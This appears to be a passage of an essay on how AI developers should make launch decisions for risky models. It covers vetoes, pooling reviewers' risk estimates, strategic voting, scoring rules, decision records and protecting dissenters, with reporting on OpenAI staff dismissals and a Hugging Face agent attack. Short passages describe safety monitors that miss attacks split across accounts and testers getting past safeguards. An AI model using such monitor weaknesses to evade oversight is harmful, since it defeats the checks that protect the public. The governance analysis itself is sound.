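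A veto can also expire unless the reviewer supports it with evidence. If an unsupported veto lapses after a week, a wrongful hold delays the launch by a week instead of two months. But the company must not demand proof of danger, as managers did before the Challenger launch. The reviewer should only have to describe a specific route to harm and a check that could rule it out. Thiokol's engineers could have used the soot from the coldest earlier launch to describe such a route.

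An override lets a higher body release the model if it gives written reasons. NASA's administrator did much the same when he approved the launch of STS-121 despite two "no go" answers. An override protects the company from a reviewer who is wrong, but it can become a formality if the person who wants the launch also grants the override. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the board of directors override an ethics board by the same voting majority. It is unclear how that rule would apply when one person holds the veto, so the company should set the required majority in advance.

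*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) includes a sample charter for a university committee in which any member can start a veto, but five of the eight members must vote to complete it. The committee publishes its decision with reasons. Requiring five votes almost eliminates wrongful holds. But if each member independently objects to 60% of dangerous models, five or more will object to only 59% of them, so the committee stops about as many dangerous models as one member with a full veto would. A member who alone sees a danger is guaranteed a hearing, but must persuade four others to stop the launch.

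An objection could trigger more testing instead of an automatic hold. The five reviewers described earlier each object to 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The earlier test costs 0.2H, catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. If one objection triggers the test and two or more hold the model, the company holds 4% of safe models, compared with 23% under a full veto, but releases 3.3% of dangerous ones, compared with 1.0%. The expected loss is 0.24H, almost the same as the 0.25H for a full veto. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, the loss would fall to 0.16H. The value of this rule therefore depends on the test's accuracy, and a full hold is safer when no test could settle the objection.

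Under these limits, a biosecurity reviewer could hold a model for a week by naming a route to severe harm and a test for it. If the model failed the test, or if nobody could run it in time, the hold would continue until a fixed majority of the board overrode it in writing.

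## Guard against reports slanted to move the result

A reviewer without a veto can sometimes block a launch by exaggerating. If a company takes the plain mean of five risk estimates and holds back any model whose mean is above 2%, one estimate above 10% blocks the launch even if everyone else reports zero. A well-meaning reviewer who puts the risk at 3% may report 50% because they think the others are complacent and want to make sure the company waits.

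### What one false report can do

The logarithmic pool of the five honest estimates (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 20%) is 1.2%, so the company releases the model. If the reviewer who believes 3% reports 50%, the pool rises to 2.3% and the company holds the model. Any report above about 32% from that reviewer would be enough to hold it.

A reviewer who wants the launch can undo this with a much smaller lie. If the reviewer whose estimate is 0.1% reports 0.04%, the pooled estimate falls back to 1.9%. Colleagues would probably question a jump from 3% to 50%, but hardly anyone could say why a risk is 0.1% rather than 0.04%. The logarithmic pool therefore favours people who want to launch, because their false reports are harder to notice.

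The plain mean instead favours anyone who wants to hold the model. The honest mean is 4.9%, and the false report of 50% raises it to 14.3%. If the four less worried reviewers all reported zero, the mean would fall only to 4%, and the company would still hold the model. Only the reviewer at 20% can get it released, by reporting 5.6% or less, so anyone who wants the launch has a reason to pressure that reviewer.

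The median stays at 1% whether the fourth reviewer reports 3% or 50%.

### Why the median resists exaggeration

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, every rule sometimes rewards a lie unless it lets one person dictate the result or can never choose some of the outcomes. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, looked for rules that never reward a lie when preferences are single-peaked. A reviewer's preferences are single-peaked if they like one pooled figure best and, on either side of it, always prefer a figure closer to it.

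Suppose each reviewer wants the pooled figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate. The reviewer at 3% would like to raise the median from 1%, but any report above 1% leaves it unchanged, and a report below 1% would move it further from 3%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the reviewers at 0.1% and 0.3%, and the reviewer at 1% already has the ideal result. Nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Duncan Black showed this for the median in 1948, as *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts. Moulin described all the rules that have this property and treat everyone alike. Each one adds some fixed reports to the real ones and takes the median of the whole set.

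A company can make the median more cautious by adding fixed ballots. If it adds two ballots of 100% to the five estimates, the median of the seven is 3%, the second-highest real estimate, and the company holds the model. This is the same as letting two objections hold a model, the quota that suited a loss ratio of 49 in the earlier voting example. One reviewer reporting 20% still can't hold the model alone, whether or not the report is honest. A rule based only on the numbers treats both cases the same way, so a company that wants to act on one honest alarm has to examine the reasons for it.

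The median also fails when a reviewer cares more about the launch decision than about the figure. Suppose the reviewer at 1% wants a hold because they tolerate a risk of only 0.5%. They can get the hold by reporting 5%, which raises the plain median to 3%. The false report helps them because they disagree with the company's threshold, rather than with the other estimates.

Preferences can also fail to be single-peaked if the company can test the model first. With the cut-offs calculated earlier, two reviewers recommend release, two recommend a test and one recommends a hold, so the median recommendation is a test. Suppose the reviewer who wants a hold thinks a test would only give false comfort, and so prefers release to a test. By recommending release, that reviewer creates a majority for release and makes it the median.

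### Voting against your own evidence

Reviewers can also vote strategically, choosing a vote for its effect on the result instead of following their own evidence. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that this can be rational even when everyone wants the same outcome. A vote matters only when it would change the result, so a rational voter considers what the other voters must have seen in that case.

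In the earlier panel of five, each reviewer is right 80% of the time, 10% of models are dangerous and the threshold is 2%. Under majority rule, one reviewer's vote decides the result only if exactly two of the other four object. If those four vote honestly, two have seen signs of danger and two haven't. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong should then put the probability of danger at 2.7%, which is above the threshold, and vote to hold.

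Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore assume that the others have seen good evidence of it, and vote to convict. In their model, requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

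The jury model applies to a launch panel where everyone must approve, with release in place of conviction. A reviewer who has found evidence of danger can change the result only if the other four approve. If those four vote honestly, their approvals mean the probability of danger is only 0.17%, so the reviewer should approve too. But if everyone reasoned this way, approvals would contain no information. In the model's solution, reviewers who have found evidence of danger approve about 24% of the time, which makes approving and objecting equally good for them.

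| Panel and rule | How reviewers vote | Dangerous models released | Safe models held | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, one objection holds | Honestly | 0.03% | 67% | 0.61H |
| Five, one objection holds | Strategically | 0.9% | 56% | 0.55H |
| Ten, one objection holds | Strategically | 1.3% | 60% | 0.61H |
| Five, two objections hold | Honestly | 0.7% | 26% | 0.27H |

Under the veto rule, strategic voting leads to the release of about 30 times as many dangerous models. The expected loss still falls slightly, because one objection was too few to justify blocking a launch with this panel, and strategic reviewers partly correct for that by objecting less often. Doubling the panel to ten makes it more common both to release dangerous models and to block safe ones.

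With a quota of two, reviewers have no reason to vote against their evidence. A vote matters only if exactly one colleague objects. In that case, a reviewer who has found signs of danger would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 2.7% and object, while one who hasn't would put it at 0.17% and approve. A company can therefore remove much of the temptation to vote strategically by choosing the quota that fits its loss ratio. Sometimes that quota is one, as it was for the five reviewers who objected to only 5% of safe models.

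Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested whether people vote this way in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each participant saw a clue that was right 70% of the time, and groups of three or six then voted on whether to "convict". When conviction required a unanimous vote and there was no discussion, 36% of people whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict in groups of three, and 48% did in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%.

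People did vote strategically, but they adjusted too little to the size of the group. Under the theory, wrongful convictions should rise from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six. At the observed voting rates, they would instead fall from about 17% to 7% if people voted independently. The groups also convicted fewer innocents under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer. The experiment is good evidence that some people vote against their own clue, but poor evidence that vetoes backfire as badly as the theory predicts.

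### What discussion changes

Launch reviewers talk before they vote, unlike the jurors in the original model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added communication to that model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. With either change, honest voting could be rational under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then did better than any other rule. Once reviewers have shared what they know, they don't have to infer each other's information by assuming their own vote is decisive.

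In Coughlan's model, though, jurors reveal their information honestly only if their preferences are close enough. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) gives an example. Two of four jurors will convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and the other two only if it is above 60%. If two of their four clues point to guilt, the probability is 50%, and the jurors disagree even after sharing everything. Each juror may therefore gain by misreporting a clue. Reviewers with different private thresholds have the same problem, which is another reason for the company to set one threshold.

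Some disagreement may be tolerable. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) presents a model that also accounts for how consistent people's information is. In that model, members could often share all their information and vote honestly even when they might disagree at the end.

Gerardi and Yariv proved that, with unrestricted discussion, all voting rules except the two unanimity rules allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Reviewers can agree on a decision during discussion and then all vote for it, so no single vote changes the result under a quota of two or three. When each reviewer has a veto, one person can still change the result by defecting, so the set of possible outcomes is smaller. The proof shows only that the same decisions are possible under each non-unanimous quota, and a panel might still decide differently under one than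 another. It suggests that a company should worry more about whether reviewers speak honestly in the meeting than about moving the quota from two to three.

Theorists still disagree about the effects of requiring unanimity. Gerardi and Yariv describe work by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen in which members' preferences were private, and majority rule led to more information sharing and fewer errors than unanimity. In the jury experiment, people who could signal their clues before voting revealed much of what they knew, but less than Coughlan predicted.

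### Careers and reputations

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how a conflict of interest limits what an adviser can credibly communicate through cheap talk, meaning messages that the adviser can send without penalty and the listener can't verify. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely, and an executive wants the level of caution to match the danger. A reviewer always wants 0.1 more caution than that. If the executive took exact reports at face value, the reviewer would add 0.1 to each one, and the executive would learn to subtract it.

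The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages. The reviewer says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the executive responds with caution of 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the reviewer wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the reviewer gains nothing by misreporting. If the reviewer wanted at least 0.25 more caution than the executive, no message would be credible. An executive who knows that reviewers have different priorities may therefore learn little more from a report of "3.2%" than from a report of "high".

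Reviewers may also slant reports to look competent. In 2007, Bauke Visser and Otto Swank studied committees of experts with this motive and found that they tend to present a united front. As an invented example, suppose half of all experts are able and always right, while the rest guess. If two experts agree, an observer should raise the chance that either one is able from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. Both therefore look better if they settle their dispute in private and report a single view, even though the chief executive needed to know about the dispute. A reviewer who fears dismissal has a stronger reason to agree to this.

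Private first estimates help here because the facilitator receives them before the panel has agreed on what to say. They help less if everyone expects the chief executive to see who gave each estimate.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A company could try to reward honesty directly with a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) defines a scoring rule as proper if an honest report gives the forecaster the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

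The quadratic score is a simple example. If a reviewer reports r, the score is 1 − (1 − r)² if the harm happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. A reviewer who really believes the probability is p expects to score:

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The reviewer controls only the last term, which is smallest when r equals p. Lying therefore raises the expected penalty by (r − p)². If a full point is worth $10,000, a reviewer who believes the probability is 3% but reports 50% loses an extra $2,200 or so on average.

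But a reviewer who believes the risk is 1% and reports 0.1% loses only 81 cents. The quadratic score barely penalizes the small understatements that distort a logarithmic pool most, and a reviewer's company shares could easily be worth more than the penalty. The company could try to cancel that financial interest by paying reviewers whatever they would lose from a hold, but it would have to know the amount.

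It should also pay each reviewer based on their own score, without a prize for the best. If only the winner gains, a forecaster may do better with an extreme report that occasionally comes first than with an honest one that usually comes second.

### A hold leaves the forecast untested

Even a strictly proper scoring rule can't score a forecast without an outcome. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could check forecasts of the harm from releasing it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies this problem in markets where experts forecast the effects of several actions and a decision maker then chooses one. Nobody can score forecasts about the actions not chosen, so experts may gain by steering the choice.

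Suppose reviewers earn the quadratic score after a release and a flat fee after a hold. If the fee is zero, they all have a reason to understate the risk so that the model is released. If the fee is 1, the highest possible score, they have a reason to overstate the risk. A fee of about 0.98 works better, because reviewers expect to earn more from a release if they put the risk below 2%, and more from a hold if they put it somewhat above that. But a reviewer who believes the risk is 3% can report 50% to make sure of the hold, and loses nothing because the company will never score the report.

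*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast can reward dishonesty under any scoring rule. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market is strictly proper only if the decision maker chooses at random and gives every action some chance. The market then divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so scores count for more when that action was unlikely.

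Using random decisions to keep launch forecasts honest would require the company to release some models that its own panel judged too dangerous. If it released one in 100 of them, a model with a 20% risk of severe harm would have a 0.2% chance of causing it. Over 50 such models, the chance of at least one causing severe harm would be about 10%. The company could cut the release rate to one in a million, but it would then have to pay up to $1 billion for a forecast normally worth $1,000 if the model were released. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off between bad choices and extreme payments.

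The people who might die have not agreed to take part in the lottery. It would also work only if reviewers believed that the company would go through with a release it knew to be dangerous. Randomising is more reasonable for choices with small, reversible harms, such as which of two acceptable warning messages to show users.

Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a decision maker can reward one expert for an honest recommendation without using a lottery. The 0.98 fee would work this way for a single reviewer, but it wouldn't reveal whether that reviewer's estimate is 3% or 30%, and the result doesn't cover a panel.

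The creditworthiness paper suggests having experts report at the same time, without seeing one another's forecasts. Each expert is then unsure which action will be chosen, and under certain conditions this uncertainty can replace the lottery. On a launch panel, a plain mean would undermine that uncertainty, because anyone who reports more than 10% knows that a hold will follow.

Proxy forecasting scores each person against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to use. A company can therefore score reviewers even after it holds a launch, but the method also rewards them for predicting one another's forecasts. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will score very well even if their forecasts are wrong.

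### Make a slanted report harder to sustain

The median needs no payments or outcomes, and a company can make it more cautious by adding fixed ballots. If the company prefers the plain mean, it can also guard against exaggeration by checking the reasons for the highest estimate.

Separating risk estimates from recommendations deals with a different motive for slanting, which is disagreement with the company's threshold. The reviewer who believes the risk is 1% but tolerates only 0.5% could report 1%, recommend a hold, and explain in a sentence why the threshold is too high. A determined reviewer could still lie, because the company would still apply its threshold to the estimates. But people have less reason to disguise a value judgement as a probability if the chief executive will read the judgement directly.

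Breaking the question into parts makes a lie easier to spot. In the earlier example, each attack had a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm, and reviewers expected ten or thirty attacks a year. Someone who wanted to report a 50% annual risk would have to predict about 690 attacks a year, and colleagues could ask where that number came from.

The company can then score the parts it will be able to check. Seed questions already measure skill, and scoring them with a proper scoring rule also rewards honesty. The best ones will be answered whether or not the company launches, such as whether outside testers will get past the safeguards within 200 hours. The number of attacks after release doesn't qualify, because it would stay unknown if the company held the launch. The company must also commit to finishing the tests even after a hold, or reviewers could again avoid being scored by stopping the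 launch.

A reviewer could answer these questions honestly and still slant the overall estimate. The company can limit this by calculating the overall estimate from its parts instead of asking for it separately. The reviewer could then slant it only through parts that nobody can score, such as the 0.1% chance that an attack causes severe harm, so the panel should ask mostly about those parts.

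## Record the decision, the dissent and the conditions for reversal

Whatever rule the company uses, one person usually makes the final decision and may reject the rule's result. A written record lets the board, an auditor or the next launch panel see what the reviewers believed, which rule the company applied and whether anyone departed from it. The chief executive should receive most of the record before deciding, then add the decision and the reasons for it.

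### What goes in the record

The table shows a record for the five reviewers. The first estimates, the fault and the test are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Release to all paying customers on 1 December with the current safeguards |
| First estimates | 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 30% (mean 6.7%) |
| Final estimates | 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 20% (mean 4.9%) |
| Reasons for changes | Two reviewers went up after learning that the monitor misses attacks split across several accounts. One went down after learning that staff had tightened the account checks. |
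| Rule chosen beforehand | Hold if the plain mean is above 2% |
| Other rules | Median (1.0%), logarithmic pool (1.2%) and majority vote: release. Quota of two objections: hold. |
| What would change the result | A highest estimate of 5.6% or less |
| Dissent | We would release. The split attacks worked on harmless test tasks, and nobody has shown that they work on dangerous ones. (Reviewers at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%) |
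| Decision | Hold, with no override |
| Reopen if | Staff repair the monitor and it catches at least 190 of 200 split attacks by outside testers. The reviewer at 20% has said that this would lower their estimate to 2%. |

More reviewers here oppose the hold than support it, so the "minority report" should come from whoever the decision goes against, whether or not they are a minority. They should write it themselves, as NASA's two objectors did on the STS-121 certificate. The chair can attach a reply but should not edit the report.

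If the chief executive releases the model anyway, they should state in writing whether they reject the estimate or the threshold. An executive who rejects the estimate should identify the faulty step in the alarmed reviewer's argument. An executive who accepts the 4.9% estimate and still releases the model is treating the loss ratio as at most about 19, when the company had set it at 49. The board can then ask what justified the change.

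A condition for reversal should name a measurement, a limit, a deadline and a person who will check it. A condition like "if the risk rises materially" is useless, because people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether it has risen. In the example, a passed test would lower the mean to about 1.3%, and the company could release the model. Because the reviewer committed to a new estimate before the test, neither side can easily change its demands afterwards. A decision to release also needs conditions for reversal, such as a number of successful attacks that would make the company withdraw the model.

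### Make it readable for an executive

An executive may read only the first page. For that page, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram that rates at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence in the conclusion. Their cyber misuse example has a low rating for numerical confidence, which they expect would prompt questions.

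They also suggest that the evaluator sign a "sentencing statement". In it, the evaluator judges the safety claim, confirms that they have looked for doubts and biases, and identifies evidence that could disprove the claim. That evidence is a natural source of conditions for reversal.

Barrett and colleagues advise describing a risk by the chance that it happens, because people take more risks when they hear the chance that it won't. Patients, for example, are more likely to accept a drug when told it has "a 90% chance of no side-effects" than when told it has a 10% chance of them. But a company that has set its threshold from the loss ratio has already allowed for caution, so it would do better to give both the 4.9% chance of severe harm and the 95.1% chance of none.

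A single agreement rating could also hide the reviewer's 20% estimate, so the page should list all five estimates. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such pages in randomised trials and excluding their designers from the feedback rounds. A company could start by asking a few executives to read a page and explain what would reverse the decision.

### What developers have promised to write down

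OpenAI's published commitments cover part of such a record. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. The promise to publish covers only decisions to deploy, so it did not oblige the company to explain why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

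OpenAI has also promised to acknowledge publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do this only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's frontier AI law, comes closer to requiring conditions for reversal. OpenAI promises that when it justifies accepting a model's risks, it will include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities.

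OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. But customers may keep using the old model after the new release, so the conditions in a launch record should apply until the company withdraws the model.

OpenAI could apparently keep all these commitments and still file only the chair's reasons.

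Outside review can catch errors in a record. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report, for example, caught the miscounted staff survey. But reviewers can check only what they are shown. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but excluded some information, including model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot. These limits may be reasonable, but the record should list them, because an assessor who never saw the disputed evidence could not have objected to it.

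### Can dissent reach the record?

Even a good form does little good if reviewers are afraid to fill it in. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Hindustan Times reported that security staff investigating a leak had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside safety researcher.

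According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. The company denied that the decision was about safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It did not publish details of the violations.

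The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was part of his job, because he was OpenAI's main technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He is inferring the company's motive, and nobody outside OpenAI can check either account without the evidence from the investigation.

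The three set out their concerns in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the industry must keep its models monitorable. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that received access in November.

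The evidence that staff are afraid is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public. There is also some evidence that OpenAI had tolerated criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post from before Korbak's dismissal in which he said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. It's unclear whether any of the three had formally objected to a launch.

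The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because the remaining staff can't tell which conduct was allowed. In the earlier example, when a reviewer was asked by name and appeared to agree, there was only a 5% chance that they had an unspoken objection. If fear reduced how often the reviewer voiced objections from 95% of the time to 70%, that chance would rise to 23%.

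A warning can also reach executives and then go no further. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. They asked for answers by 13 November, but it's unclear whether OpenAI gave any.

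David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that the company was sprinting between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields and to develop new science before building much more capable systems.

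Robinson thought he should have stayed to press for change but found this next to impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding outside evaluation and monitoring. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim about pausing training or holding back models. Robinson's position gave him good knowledge of how OpenAI prepared its reports, but his complaint about pace and culture doesn't show that anyone removed an objection from a launch file.

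Companies also have a legal reason to keep doubts out of writing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and complained that it had answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations. A reviewer's written estimate of 20% could become evidence against a company in such a case, but the company could also use the record to show that it had examined the warning and had reasons for its decision.

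A company can make dissent safer by sending each signed statement to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time. It should also write down what staff may tell outside assessors and through which channels. Before dismissing someone who has recently filed a dissent, the company should give the committee its reasons and evidence in writing. This would protect reviewers from retaliation and help the company defend a legitimate dismissal. Details of how to defeat a safeguard can go in a restricted annex, so that the need to keep them secret doesn't prevent the committee from reading the rest.

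### Learn from past launches

Records let a company check its reviewers' estimates without relying on anyone's memory. If the company keeps their estimates from before and after discussion, it can also check whether discussion helps. When the first estimates of checkable quantities, such as how many attacks the monitor will catch, are usually closer to the actual results than the final ones, the meetings are making the panel less accurate.

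The company can also apply several aggregation rules to its old files to see where they would have led to different decisions, but it will learn slowly which rule is better. Suppose it considers six launches a year, and the mean and the median would lead to different decisions on one in five. If it releases half of these disputed models, it will see the results of about six disputed releases in ten years. Even if each carries a 5% risk of severe harm, there is a 74% chance that none of the six causes any.

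The same problem applies to overrides. If an executive overrides three holds on models that each carry a 5% risk, there is an 86% chance that nothing goes wrong, even if all three decisions were bad.

A company can learn faster from smaller questions. If each record lists four conditions that someone will check within three months, and reviewers estimate the probability of each, six launches a year give each reviewer 24 estimates to compare with the results. Results about the same model or safeguard add less information.

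Old incidents can also serve as tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors needed to find, and it would also need to know how often they raise false alarms during ordinary work. A company that tests a new launch rule on old files should include the releases that went well, because a rule that stops every bad release may also stop most of the good ones.
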